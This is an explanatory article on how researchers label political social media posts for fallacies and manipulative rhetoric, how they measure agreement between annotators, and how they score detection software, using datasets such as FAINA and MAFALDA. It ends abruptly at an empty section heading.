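# Labelling and detecting manipulative rhetoric in political social media posts

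## How political posts are labelled for manipulative rhetoric

Manipulative rhetoric influences readers by something other than good reasons. For example, a politician might misrepresent an opponent's proposal as a sillier one, or a campaigner might call a modest tax "robbery". Since at least 2017, researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have built collections of texts in which people mark such passages by hand and name the rhetorical device used in each. Researchers use these collections to study political talk and to train software to look for the same devices in new posts.

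Fact-checkers judge whether a claim is true, while annotators who label fallacies judge how the author is trying to persuade. A post can therefore make a true claim and still be labelled as fallacious. *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025), which introduced a dataset of Italian Twitter posts called FAINA, gives the example of an author who argues that global warming is untrue because the river Dora is full of water. Even if the river is full, annotators label the post as cherry picking, because one full river is not enough evidence for that conclusion. Under the FAINA guidelines, they judge only whether the argument holds up, and set aside both the truth of the statement and their own politics.

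*Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation* (Stefanovitch and Piskorski, 2023) reports on a campaign in which about 40 people labelled news articles in six languages. Some of them, particularly media analysts, kept tying the labels to fact-checking, against the written rules.

Labelling manipulative rhetoric is partly meant to educate readers. In *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026*, an overview of their competition built on FAINA, Ramponi and Tonelli (2026) argue that recognising fallacies could limit the spread of misleading content and help people think critically. The European Commission similarly argues that teaching readers how persuasion works helps them resist undue influence.

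A *fallacy* is an argument that seems sound but is not, although researchers disagree about how broadly to apply the word. A *persuasion technique* is any use of language meant to influence readers, whether or not it forms an argument. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) lists 25 techniques in six groups and defines two of the groups, calls and manipulative wording, as something other than argument. *Misinformation* is false or misleading content shared without meaning harm, while *disinformation* is such content spread to deceive or for political or economic gain. Both definitions follow the European Commission's *Online disinformation* page.

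A post can be full of fallacies and still be true, or tell a lie in neutral prose. It is also hard in many cases, and perhaps impossible, to tell deliberate deception from the accidental kind, according to *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024), a report from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO).

### One post, four labels

The following post is invented. A mayor has proposed a lower speed limit around schools, and a resident writes:

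> The mayor wants a 30 km/h limit near schools. So she wants to take our cars away, and that lunacy would strand every pensioner in town. Either we stop her now or certain interests get everything they want.

An annotator works through the post with a list of categories and annotation guidelines, which are written rules on what to label and how. They attach each label to a *span*, a stretch of words. The table gives the four spans and, for comparison, the average length of spans in the same category in FAINA. A token is a word or a punctuation mark.

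| Label | Span in the invented post | Length in words | Average length in FAINA, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman | "The mayor wants … every pensioner in town" | 26 | 36.3 |
| Loaded language | "lunacy" | 1 | 2.5 |
| False dilemma | "Either we stop her … everything they want" | 12 | 15.9 |
| Vagueness | "certain interests get everything they want" | 6 | 9.1 |

A strawman is a distorted version of an opponent's position, which the author attacks instead of the real one. For example, a mayor proposes a speed limit, and a resident attacks it as a plan to confiscate cars. Under the FAINA rules, the labelled span includes both the reported argument and the attack on it, which is why strawman spans are so long.

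Loaded language is the use of words with strong emotional force, positive or negative, to sway the reader. An example is writing "lunacy" where "plan" would have given the same information.

The last sentence is a false dilemma, a claim that only two options exist when there are more. The town could try the limit for six months, or apply it only during school hours. The span has to include both options given in the sentence.

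Vagueness covers wording that is unclear or shifts in meaning, and so may mislead readers. For example, a post that refers only to "certain interests" leaves each reader to decide who they are and what they want.

The spans overlap. "Lunacy" sits inside the strawman, and the vague claim takes up half of the false dilemma, so seven of the post's 38 words carry two labels. Ramponi and colleagues tell annotators to pick the smallest unit of text that expresses a fallacy, and to mark every fallacy that applies, even when several fall on the same words. For 16 of FAINA's 20 categories, at least half of the tokens under the label also carry another one. FAINA's posts average about 41 tokens, and each annotator found an average of 3.8 spans per post, so the invented post is not unusually dense.

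### Labelling whole posts and labelling spans

Some projects label each post as a whole instead of marking spans. The FadeIT competition had tasks of both kinds. In post-level detection, the software must name every category that occurs in the post. In span-level detection, it must also identify the words in which each category occurs.

Span labels can be converted into post labels, but not the other way round. Ramponi and Tonelli produced their post-level data by listing the distinct categories among each post's spans. The invented post would become a list of four category names, and the list would be no longer if the resident had added "madness" and "disgrace" to "lunacy". Post labels are enough to count how many of a party's posts contain a strawman, but a teacher who wants to show a class where the manipulation occurs needs the spans.

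For span-level work, the organisers split each post into tokens and tag each token as beginning a span, continuing one or lying outside all spans. A token under two labels gets two tags. For example, "lunacy" would be tagged as continuing a strawman and beginning a span of loaded language.

Two annotators agreed on only some of the labels for one post in the competition data. The post's author cites an "American study" on a mutation that spreads four times faster, then adds a clause about what is needed. Both annotators labelled the words "American study" as an appeal to authority and as vagueness. One labelled everything after the colon as evading the burden of proof, the category for claims made without support, and also labelled the final three tokens as a hasty generalisation. Besides "American study", the other annotator labelled only the last four tokens, as doubt. The organisers treat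 both versions as valid.

### Measuring agreement between annotators

*Inter-annotator agreement* measures how closely people agree when they label the same text independently. The obvious measure, a count of the cases where their labels match, is badly misleading for rare categories.

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 posts, and each marks 5 as containing a strawman. They both mark 3 of these posts, each marks 2 that the other doesn't, and neither marks the remaining 93. They agree on 96 of the 100 posts, a *raw agreement* of 96%.

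But two people ticking 5 posts each at random would also match most of the time, simply because both would leave nearly everything blank. The chance that both tick a given post is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The chance that both leave it blank is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Together that makes 0.905, or 90.5% agreement by luck alone. *Cohen's kappa* takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that anyone could have achieved above chance:

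κ = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.055 / 0.095 ≈ 0.58

The annotators' agreement is a bit more than halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If they had marked entirely different posts, raw agreement would still have been 90%, but kappa would have fallen to about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives a more extreme example from biology. In a text of over 19,000 tokens, of which about 200 belong to the phenomenon of interest, two annotators who each marked a completely different 200 would still agree on 98% of the data.

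Kappa has its own weakness, because very few cases determine its value when a category is rare. If the two annotators had agreed on 4 strawmen instead of 3, kappa would have risen from 0.58 to 0.79.

According to Artstein, computational linguists usually treat agreement values above 0.8 as reliable and accept somewhat lower ones in some circumstances. Agreement on persuasion labels rarely comes close to 0.8. Before more experienced annotators had reviewed the labels, Stefanovitch and Piskorski measured agreement of 0.342 on a related scale, where the recommended minimum is 0.667. Even high agreement would not prove the labels correct, since two people can misread a text in the same way.

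*Krippendorff's alpha* is a related measure of agreement between annotators. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators who have both labelled every item, and in its basic form it treats all disagreements as equally serious. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some skipped items, and can weight disagreements by severity. For example, confusing loaded language with name-calling might count less than confusing it with a strawman.

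Both measures are simplest to use when the items are fixed in advance, as whole posts are. With spans, each annotator decides where an item starts and stops. If one annotator begins the strawman in the invented post at "The mayor" and another begins it at "So", they have found the same strawman, but a word-by-word comparison would record nine disagreements. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026), which describes the labelling of 3,922 spans in Indian news articles, notes that minor boundary differences lower agreement.

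The *gamma* measures deal with this by matching spans before comparing them. According to Mathet's *The Agreement Measure γcat* (2017), the method first pairs the spans from two annotators that most plausibly correspond. It scores each pair for differences in position and label, and counts unpaired spans against agreement. Then it compares the total with what randomly reshuffled annotations would give. A companion measure, gamma-cat, ignores position as far as possible and measures only whether the paired spans have the same label. Ramponi and colleagues chose these measures over alpha because FAINA's spans vary greatly in length and often overlap.

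### Scoring a detector

Researchers train software on part of a labelled collection and test it on posts left out of training. *Accuracy*, the share of decisions that match the annotators' labels, is misleading here for the same reason as raw agreement, because a detector that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate on 100 posts with 5 strawmen. According to Sebastiani, the F1 measure has gradually replaced accuracy as the standard for yes-or-no classification.

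The F1 score combines a detector's *precision*, the share of its flags that are right, with its *recall*, the share of true cases that it finds. Suppose a collection contains 10 posts with strawmen, and a detector flags 8 posts, 6 of them correctly. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector cannot get a good score by flagging every post or by flagging only the clearest case.

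When labels mark spans of text, a detector can be partly right, and the FadeIT organisers give it credit in proportion to the tokens that match. For example, a detector that marked only the second sentence of the invented post as a strawman would find 17 of the 26 words.

A detector that handles 20 categories has 20 F1 scores, and two methods are commonly used to get a single overall score. *Micro-averaging* pools all the decisions and computes one F1 score from them, so frequent categories dominate. *Macro-averaging* takes the plain average of the 20 scores, so every category counts equally.

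The gap becomes clear if the strawman detector also has to flag loaded language. The same collection has 90 cases of loaded language, and the detector flags 90 and gets 81 right, for an F1 of 0.90. The macro average is then 0.78 and the micro average 0.88. If the detector stopped flagging strawmen, the macro average would drop to 0.45, but the micro average would drop only to 0.85. Anyone who saw only the micro average would have little reason to suspect that the detector had become useless for strawmen. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) makes the general point that no perfect measure can exist, because reducing a table of right and wrong decisions to one number is bound to lose information.

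Real data is just as imbalanced. FAINA's two annotators together marked 2,484 spans of loaded language, 109 strawmen, 90 false dilemmas and 20 cases of circular reasoning. Ramponi and Tonelli ranked entries in FadeIT's post-level task by micro-averaged F1. A team called TiGRO won with 56.4 out of 100, and its macro average was 33.4. A team called UNICA came fourth with 49.7 but had the highest macro average, 36.8, helped by its results on rare categories.

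## What counts as a fallacy, and how the lists of categories differ

Two annotators who work from different lists can give the same post different labels without either making a mistake. The lists are based on different definitions of a fallacy, and philosophers had not agreed on one when the lists were written.

### Three definitions of a fallacy

The traditional definition of a fallacy is an argument that seems valid but is not. In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises, the reasons given for it, are true. Ramponi and colleagues start from this definition and cite the philosopher Charles Hamblin for it, although Hamblin set it out in *Fallacies* (1970) largely to criticise how textbooks had used it. He complained that they repeated a worn-out treatment of the subject, and that logicians had no theory of fallacies to match their theories of correct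 reasoning.

The definition excludes circular reasoning, which every textbook counts as a fallacy. "The limit is unfair because it is unfair" is valid, since the conclusion cannot be false if the premise is true. More often, the definition's standard of validity rejects arguments that people accept. "The road is icy, so drive slowly" is logically invalid because the premise doesn't guarantee the conclusion, but nobody would object to it. Whether an argument seems valid also depends on who is reading it. Macagno (2022), in *Argumentation profiles and the manipulation of common ground*, adds that people in real exchanges can rarely establish that their premises are true, and argue mostly from what their listeners already accept. He concludes that validity and true premises are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good argument.

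Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, two Dutch theorists of argumentation, proposed a different test in the 1980s. They drew up rules for an ideal discussion, in which two parties try to resolve a disagreement on its merits. The best-known version has ten rules, and a fallacy is any move that breaks one. A speaker who attacks a strawman breaks the rule that an attack must concern the position the other side actually took. Someone who refuses to defend a claim when challenged breaks the rule on the burden of proof, and someone who uses unclear or ambiguous wording breaks the rule on language. Under this theory a fallacy need not be a bad argument, or an argument at all, so threatening an opponent into silence is a fallacy because it ends the discussion.

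These rules suit a debate between two people better than a political post. A campaigner who writes to 50,000 followers may have no opponent present and may not want to resolve anything, so an annotator must first imagine the discussion the post belongs to.

The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton started from patterns of argument that are often legitimate, called *argumentation schemes*. Each scheme has critical questions that must have good answers for an argument of that kind to be good. For example, a resident makes an argument from expert opinion if he says that a lower speed limit will prevent injuries because the county's road engineer says so. The critical questions include whether the engineer is an expert in the relevant field, whether she really said it, whether other experts agree and whether she has an interest in the outcome. If the answers are good, the argument gives a reason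 to accept the conclusion until someone produces a better reason against it. It becomes fallacious when the speaker uses the pattern in a way that blocks such questions or works against the purpose of the conversation. Whether an attack on a person's character is legitimate also depends on how it is used. It is usually irrelevant in a debate about speed limits, but a lawyer can legitimately show that a witness has lied before.

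The choice of definition affects how posts are labelled. The FAINA guidelines illustrate appeal to authority with a post that cites the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, to support the claim that migrants lower everyone's wages. Under the guidelines, the label applies when an author relies on an authority without further evidence. An annotator using Walton's questions would also need to find out what the bank had said and how good its evidence was. Since central banks do study wages, that annotator might decide the argument is not a fallacy.

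### Does a fallacy have to be an argument?

*MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that merges earlier fallacy datasets, takes the strictest position. It defines an argument as a conclusion and one or more premises meant to establish it, and a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail the conclusion. A false claim ("Paris is the capital of England"), a slogan ("America first!") or an insult ("You are too stupid") is therefore not a fallacy, because it is not an argument. The insult becomes a fallacy when someone uses it as a premise, as in "You are stupid, therefore what you say can't be true". An appeal to pity for poor children becomes one when the speaker gives it as a reason to vote for him.

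Piskorski and colleagues list slogans and loaded words as persuasion techniques, so they do not need to claim that a slogan is bad reasoning. Ramponi and colleagues list both as fallacies, which they define as types of reasoning. That definition is in some tension with their slogan category, because they dropped posts of fewer than five tokens as unlikely to contain argumentation, yet the average slogan they labelled is 3.5 tokens long. They partly address this for loaded language by telling annotators to label it only if it plays a part in the argument.

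The following post is invented, like the one about the mayor:

> Drivers first! This crackpot scheme came from a councillor who cycles to work, so ignore it. Either we scrap it or the high street dies.

The table gives the label that fits each part best under four lists.

| Words in the post | MAFALDA | FAINA | List of 25 techniques | Macagno |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Drivers first!" | No label | Slogan | Slogans | No label |
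| "crackpot" | No label | Loaded language | Loaded language | Question-begging epithet |
| "came from a councillor who cycles to work, so ignore it" | Abusive ad hominem | Ad hominem | One of the attacks on reputation | Ad hominem, as a type of argument and not a fallacy |
| "Either we scrap it or the high street dies" | False dilemma | False dilemma | False dilemma or no choice | False dilemma |

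*Ad hominem* means an attack on the person making an argument. A *question-begging epithet* is a descriptive word that presents an unproven judgement as if everyone accepted it. The four lists agree only on the last sentence.

The strict position has a clear rationale. A single word cannot be valid or invalid, and a researcher who counts words as fallacies can no longer conclude that a post with many fallacies is badly argued. Loaded language, name calling and slogans account for 3,992 of FAINA's 11,064 spans, or 36%. Many of these would not count as fallacies under MAFALDA's rule, although some of the insults may still qualify because they serve as premises.

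The boundary is less clear in practice, because people rarely spell out their arguments in full and Helwe and colleagues therefore allow premises and conclusions to be implicit. Their example of a false dilemma, a speaker telling listeners that they are either with us or against us, has no stated conclusion. They also discuss a candidate who asks "Are you for America?" and then asks for votes. One reader infers a claim that everyone else is against America and labels it a false dilemma, while another does not. A reader willing to infer that much could also take the slogan "America first!" as a reason for cutting foreign aid. The rule excludes the slogan only if the annotator does not fill in the missing argument.

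Non-arguments such as slogans and insults should be included because political posts do much of their persuading through them. A teacher who wants pupils to notice manipulation would leave out a great deal by skipping them. Macagno's label for "crackpot" allows a compromise between the two positions. The word is not an argument, but the writer uses it to introduce the premise that the scheme is foolish without giving a reason. An annotator can object to the missing reason without claiming that the word itself is invalid.

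### How the lists grew

Philosophers have no standard list of fallacies. Aristotle named 13, and a modern catalogue cited by Helwe and colleagues has more than 300. Annotators cannot keep hundreds of definitions in mind, so each project has to choose which fallacies to label.

In 2017 Ivan Habernal and colleagues published Argotario, an online game in which players write and recognise fallacious arguments. It used an early computational list of only five fallacies: ad hominem, appeal to emotion, red herring (a distraction from the issue), hasty generalisation and irrelevant authority. Players responded to questions on general topics, and the English version yielded 909 labelled examples.

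In 2019 Giovanni Da San Martino and colleagues labelled English news articles with 18 propaganda techniques. Their list mixed errors in reasoning, such as the strawman, with choices of wording, such as repetition and loaded language, and did not sort them into groups. In 2023 Piskorski and colleagues expanded it to 23 techniques in six groups, for a collection of about 1,700 news articles in six languages. They kept most of the original techniques but renamed some. The "black-and-white fallacy" became "false dilemma or no choice", and the "thought-terminating cliché", a stock phrase that shuts down discussion, became the "conversation killer". The additions include the appeal to hypocrisy, the appeal to values and the appeal to time, the claim that now is the time to act.

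*S1 Appendix* (2024) divides the 23 techniques into attacks on reputation (five), justification (five), distraction (three), simplification (three), calls (three) and manipulative wording (four). The 25-technique version, which researchers used for a 2025 competition on Slavic languages, adds the appeal to pity under distraction and false equivalence under simplification. The appeal to fear is under justification, whereas Helwe and colleagues put both appeals under emotion.

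Elena Musi and colleagues took a narrower approach in their 2022 study of misinformation about COVID-19. Their ten fallacies are mostly failures of evidence or reasoning, such as cherry picking, false analogy and evading the burden of proof. The list includes vagueness and the strawman, but not slogans or loaded language.

FAINA combines the two traditions. Ramponi and colleagues collected 41 names from earlier work, tried them out on 15% of their posts (about 216), and merged those with similar meanings, leaving 20. They put *post hoc* (assuming that whatever follows an event was caused by it) and false cause under causal oversimplification, and the bandwagon appeal (treating popularity as proof) under appeal to authority. They counted comparing an opponent with Hitler as name calling, and equivocation (shifting the meaning of a word) as vagueness. Most of the definitions come from Musi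 and colleagues, but Ramponi and colleagues also drew on the 18 propaganda techniques because the posts were written to persuade. When scoring software, they use three groups of the 20 types, which are insufficient proof, simplification and distraction.

Helwe and colleagues also merged earlier lists, but their choices were nearly the opposite of those made by Ramponi and colleagues. Their 23 types, which are not the same as the 23 persuasion techniques, are grouped under emotion, logic and credibility, after Aristotle's three means of persuasion. They dropped red herring as too vague but kept a more specific type, the appeal to worse problems, which Ramponi and colleagues included in red herring. They also rejected appeal to emotion as too broad and split it by emotion, while in FAINA it is the second most frequent category, with 2,049 spans.

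Merging categories can hide a disagreement between annotators. Helwe and colleagues give the example of a speaker who says that a candidate won the last New Hampshire primary and will therefore win the next. One annotator may think the first win has no bearing on the second and label the argument false causality. Another may think a previous win helps but is only one factor, and label it causal oversimplification. Helwe and colleagues accept either label. Under the FAINA list, both annotators would choose causal oversimplification, even though they understood the argument differently.

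The table shows how each list treats the four categories used throughout this subject.

| List | Size | Strawman | Loaded language | False dilemma | Vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argotario (2017) | 5 | None | None | None | None |
| Propaganda techniques (2019) | 18, no groups | Own category | Own category | "Black-and-white fallacy" | Own category, with obfuscation and confusion |
| Persuasion techniques (2023 and 2025) | 23, then 25, in 6 groups | Under distraction | Under manipulative wording | Under simplification | Under manipulative wording, with obfuscation and confusion |
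| Musi and colleagues (2022) | 10 | Own category | None | None | Own category |
| Macagno (2022) | 9, in 3 strategies | Under topical irrelevance | Split among three fallacies of word use | Under presupposed facts | None, but partly covered by "ignoring qualifications" |
| MAFALDA (2023) | 23, in 3 groups | Under logic | None | Under logic | Only as equivocation, under logic |
| FAINA (2025) | 20, in 3 groups | Own category | Own category | Own category | Own category, including equivocation |

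Helwe and colleagues provide some evidence of how much the choice of list affects the labels. They discarded the existing labels on 200 texts from three earlier datasets and relabelled the texts with their own categories. In 71.5% of the texts, the old and new annotations shared at least one label or agreed that there was no fallacy. Helwe and colleagues attribute the mismatches mainly to the change of list. The new labels included 13 strawmen and 23 causal oversimplifications, while the old ones included neither. A researcher who compared the two sets of labels without looking at the lists might wrongly conclude that the writers had changed their habits.

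### Fallacies in the tweets of four leaders

Macagno's list comes from applying Walton's view to political posts. The study covers tweets by Donald Trump, Joe Biden, Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil and Matteo Salvini, then Italy's interior minister, from the first 180 days after each took office. Macagno excluded retweets, links to other people's articles, and tweets that only gave information or expressed a feeling. This left 2,657 argumentative tweets.

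Coders first identified each tweet's type of argument from a list of 13, such as arguments from consequences, from values or from expert opinion. They then judged whether the tweet contained any of nine fallacies. Ad hominem is listed as an argument type rather than a fallacy because a personal attack can be legitimate and is deceptive only when something else makes it so.

Each of the nine fallacies manipulates what Macagno calls the *common ground*, the beliefs that a speaker can assume the audience shares. A strawman misreports what someone else said. A false dilemma, a question-begging epithet or a premise stripped of its qualifications takes facts or judgements for granted. *Post hoc*, hasty generalisation and slippery slope (the prediction of an exaggerated consequence) rely on links that the audience has no reason to accept. The remaining two change what a word means or suggests. For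 example, Trump promised "real healthcare" if his plan passed, which implicitly redefined healthcare to exclude the existing system.

When two fallacies fit, coders choose the one that explains more of the deception. For example, leaving out a qualification is one fallacy, but if the speaker does this to attack the person quoted, the coder records a strawman. FAINA annotators instead mark every category that applies.

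| | Salvini | Trump | Bolsonaro | Biden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative tweets with at least one fallacy | 87.1% | 77.1% | 60.6% | 18.9% |
| Tweets with a question-begging epithet | 36.0% | 46.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| Tweets with a strawman | 14.1% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Tweets with a false dilemma | 9.4% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| Ad hominem as a share of all arguments | 25.2% | 22.9% | 15.3% | 2.0% |

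The study covered only arguments, but the most common fallacy for all four men was a fault in word choice, the question-begging epithet. Trump's favourite epithet was "fake", which appeared in 16% of his argumentative tweets, usually before "news". Salvini relied more than the others on strawmen and on changing the meaning of words.

Two coders independently labelled 530 tweets, a fifth of the collection. Their agreement on fallacies (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.776, which is unusually high for this kind of work. Agreement by category ranged from 0.324 for the "quasi-definition", which gives a word an unusual connotation, to 0.907 for the "persuasive definition", the type in the healthcare example. Nine categories are easier to distinguish than 20, and the coders had a decision tree and written tests for telling similar fallacies apart. They also didn't have to search through slogans and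 outbursts for something to label.

The comparison between the leaders is harder to interpret. Macagno chose three politicians whom researchers commonly describe as populists and only one who is not, so the results cannot show how populists in general differ from other politicians. The scores also depend on what counts as common ground. Macagno reasons that someone in national office is addressing the whole country, so premises that only supporters accept count as manipulation. Under this rule, a leader who takes divisive positions will score worse than one who sticks to uncontroversial premises, even if their reasoning is equally careful.

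Macagno's coding also depends on facts that FAINA annotators set aside. Trump wrote that the *New York Times* had apologised for its election coverage, but the newspaper's message to subscribers had said that it underestimated his chances. Coders could recognise the strawman only by checking the original message. Macagno compared all the tweets with quotations, news reports and legal documents.

The lists also differ on unsupported claims. Macagno classifies a tweet that merely lacks evidence as weak rather than fallacious, and found that such tweets made up only 1.3% to 2.8% of each leader's argumentative tweets. FAINA and the list by Musi and colleagues both include evading the burden of proof as a separate fallacy.

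### The Fallacy Fork

Maarten Boudry, Fabio Paglieri and Massimo Pigliucci doubt that any list of fallacies can do what its users want. They set out their objection, which they call the Fallacy Fork, in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* (2015). It can be put in five steps:

1. A list of fallacies is useful as a shortcut if readers can recognise a bad argument by its type, without examining its subject and context.
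2. For that to work, arguments that fit the definition of a type must be reliably bad.
3. A definition strict enough to guarantee this covers demonstrably invalid reasoning, and few real arguments fit it.
4. A definition loose enough to fit real arguments also takes in reasonable ones, because almost every known fallacy closely resembles a sound argument.
5. Readers can tell the reasonable arguments from the bad ones only by examining subject and context, which is the work that the list was supposed to save.

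*Post hoc*, for example, has a strict and a loose definition. Under the strict one, the fallacy is to claim that one event must have caused another simply because it came first. Hardly anyone argues like that. The loose one covers anyone who infers a cause from the order of events, including both a resident who credits a new speed limit for a single quiet week and a doctor who stops a new drug because a rash appeared the day after the first dose. The two arguments have the same form, so whether each is reasonable depends on what else the speaker knows about traffic or rashes.

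MAFALDA's definition has the same problem. If a fallacy is any argument whose premises do not entail the conclusion, then the doctor commits one, and so does nearly everyone who reasons from experience. Helwe and colleagues avoid this result by reading arguments generously. They say that "you should wear a mask because otherwise you could get infected" is valid during a pandemic, although the conclusion follows only with the added premise that people should avoid infection. Any argument can be made valid by adding enough premises, so what counts as a fallacy depends on which additions the annotator considers fair, rather than on the definition.

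One reply, based on Walton's approach, is to use an argument's type to decide which questions to ask about it. For example, an annotator who recognises an argument from expert opinion would check the expert's field and independence. This is a sensible use of a list, but it concedes much of the objection, because whether the argument is fallacious depends on the answers, not the category.

Followers of van Eemeren and Grootendorst can reply that they have always defined a fallacy as a broken rule in a particular discussion, not by its form, so the same words may break a rule on one occasion and not on another. Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci answer that a version of the fork applies to this theory too. A rule against irrelevant attacks is easy to accept, but knowing the rule isn't enough to decide whether a question about a councillor's bicycle is irrelevant.

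One could also answer that some categories have the fault built into their definitions. A strawman misrepresents an opponent's position, and a false dilemma leaves out options that exist. For these categories the fourth step seems wrong, because no reasonable argument fits the full definition. The definition is still hard to apply, because an annotator must know what the opponent really said or which other options were available, and the post often doesn't contain that information.

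The labelled collections are relevant to the third step but do not settle it. Macagno found fallacies in most of the argumentative tweets of three leaders, so faults that coders can identify fairly consistently are not rare. But the coders relied on context and fact-checking, as we would expect if the objection is right. FAINA's average of 3.8 spans per post might mean that fallacies are very common, or that the definitions are loose enough to include ordinary persuasion. Ramponi and colleagues chose the most liked and shared posts for each month and topic, so the average doesn't describe typical posts.

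The objection is strongest when a label is treated as a verdict, and weaker when annotators have to show how the label fits the case. Helwe and colleagues require this, with a template for each fallacy. To label the invented post about the mayor as a strawman, an annotator would write down the original claim (a 30 km/h limit near schools), the distorted version (a plan to take away people's cars) and the attack on the distorted version. Another reader can then dispute any of the three entries. This takes time. The 200 texts in MAFALDA took about 130 person-hours, with an average of 12 minutes of discussion for each text.

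## Loaded language

Loaded language is the most frequent category in FAINA. Helwe and colleagues use a template for strawmen that compares an original claim with a distorted one, but a template like that would be little help here because the whole fallacy is often a single word. The annotator has to decide whether that word, in context, pushes the reader towards a judgement.

### What annotators mark

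Ramponi and colleagues define a loaded word as one that has strong emotional force and serves to influence the audience. *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy used in the Shared Task*, the taxonomy for the 2025 competition on Slavic languages, gives almost the same definition but adds that the author wants to convince the audience that an argument is valid. Its example is a complaint that someone keeps feeding people "trash".

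The FAINA guidelines list cues for annotators to look for, including swear words, slang, evaluative terms such as "infamous", dismissive phrases such as "oh, please", repetition, emojis, exclamation marks and capital letters. They also include "come on" and "obviously", which press the reader to agree but don't have much emotional force, so the list is somewhat broader than the definition.

Annotators mark the shortest possible span, so in "the vulgar profit" they mark only "vulgar". They mark loaded words that stand close together as one fallacy, as in "what a despicable father!". A loaded word still counts when it is negated, as when a writer says a plan is not "lunacy".

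One post in the guidelines reports a criminal inquiry involving two Italian politicians. The words labelled as loaded language are "bombshell", "avalanche" (of suspects) and "tremble" (what the post says the politicians are doing). The opening phrase, "culpable epidemic", sounds at least as alarming, but it is the name of an offence in Italian law and is not labelled.

A loaded word counts only if it plays a part in the argument, whatever the author intended. Suppose a resident writes, "Bloody hell, what a goal last night! Anyway, we need a bus shelter, because 200 people queue in the rain." The swearing doesn't count because it is about football. If the resident had written "the council's bloody excuses", the word would have counted, because it can lead readers to dismiss the council's reasons without considering them. The rule is harder to apply to a short, angry post on one subject, where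 almost any strong word affects how readers take the conclusion.

### How a loaded word persuades

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson gave an influential account of emotive words in the 1930s and 1940s. *Inferential Patterns of Emotive Meaning* (Macagno and Rossi, 2021) explains that he thought such words have two kinds of meaning, both of which come from speakers' habits. *Descriptive meaning* is a word's tendency to produce beliefs, and *emotive meaning* is its tendency to produce feelings and attitudes. "Terrorism", for example, describes a kind of violence and also encourages readers to condemn it.

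In a *persuasive definition*, a speaker changes what a word describes but keeps the emotion attached to it. If someone redefines "culture" as originality, an illiterate but inventive person becomes "cultured" and gets the admiration that goes with the word. In a *quasi-definition*, the speaker changes only the emotion. In one of Stevenson's examples, a character in a novel argues that blackguards are the most sincere and interesting people, while honest men are dull. He means the same people by "blackguards" as everyone else does, but he wants his listener to admire them. Macagno later counted both devices as fallacies in his study of four leaders' tweets.

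Stevenson's theory has trouble explaining how people reason with emotive words. Macagno and Rossi illustrate this with a father who tells his older son that it is bad to make a younger brother do bad things. The father has not yet condemned anything. If he then adds that tormenting the cat is bad, it follows that getting the younger brother to torment it is also bad. The argument works only if "bad" means the same thing throughout, so the word must do more than express disapproval.

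Macagno and Walton (2010), in *The Argumentative Uses of Emotive Language*, treat an emotive word as a compressed argument instead. Their example is the word "traitor", which they unpack roughly as follows:

1. Bob betrayed his friends' trust.
2. A person who betrays someone's trust is a traitor, so Bob is a traitor.
3. Traitors are bad, so Bob is bad.
4. Anyone who trusts a traitor risks betrayal, so nobody should trust Bob.

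A writer who simply calls Bob a traitor states only the conclusion of the second step. Readers who don't question the word have accepted the first step without evidence, and will probably supply the last two themselves. Similarly, the resident who called the mayor's speed limit "lunacy" never explained what was foolish about it.

Macagno and Walton argue that emotive words are often reasonable, and even necessary, when people argue about values. If Bob did betray his friends and the speaker describes how, "traitor" sums up the evidence. An emotive word becomes fallacious when it hides the need for evidence or discourages people from asking for it. For example, a prosecutor who calls the defendant "this criminal" during the trial assumes what the court has yet to decide.

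In his study of tweets, Macagno counted a word as emotive if a judgement or decision depended on it and the writer gave no other reason. Before calling it a fallacy, he compared its use with dictionary definitions and with what the audience could be expected to accept. FAINA annotators do not have to make these checks, so their label covers many words that Macagno would consider legitimate.

The FAINA definition also misses calm words that imply a judgement. Macagno and Walton cite George Orwell's essay "Politics and the English Language" (1946), which describes governments bombing defenceless villages and calling it "pacification". They also discuss how the United States called its measures against Cuba a "quarantine", which made an act of war sound like a medical precaution. An annotator looking for strong emotional force would easily miss both words, because they are used to prevent emotion.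 Counting loaded language can therefore make official statements look fairer than they are.

### Borders with similar categories

*Name calling* attaches a label to a person or group. Calling a proposal a "crackpot scheme" is loaded language, but calling someone "the fascist councillor" is name calling. The two sets of guidelines differ on "the crackpot councillor". In the Slavic competition, an insult aimed at a person counts as name calling. Ramponi and colleagues reserve that category for labels that tie the target to an ideological or minority group the target does not identify with, so "crackpot" would fit better under loaded language.

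An *appeal to emotion* does not need strong words. The FAINA example is a post about a demonstration that is "angry, dignified, and orderly" and "wants justice". The wording is fairly restrained, but the overall description invites sympathy for the marchers. In practice, appeals to emotion are hard to separate from loaded language. The words most typical of them in FAINA include strong ones, such as the Italian for "disgust" and "shame", and the guidelines mention emojis as a common sign of both categories.

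*Exaggeration* misstates how large or important something is, and it can do so without emotive words. "The new limit will add an hour to every school run" is an example, and timing the journeys would show that it is wrong. Exaggeration is a separate category in the Slavic competition, along with its opposite, minimisation, such as passing off an insult as a joke. In FAINA, which has no such category, the "avalanche" of suspects is labelled as loaded language, although an annotator using the competition's categories might reasonably have called it an exaggeration.

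### Hard cases

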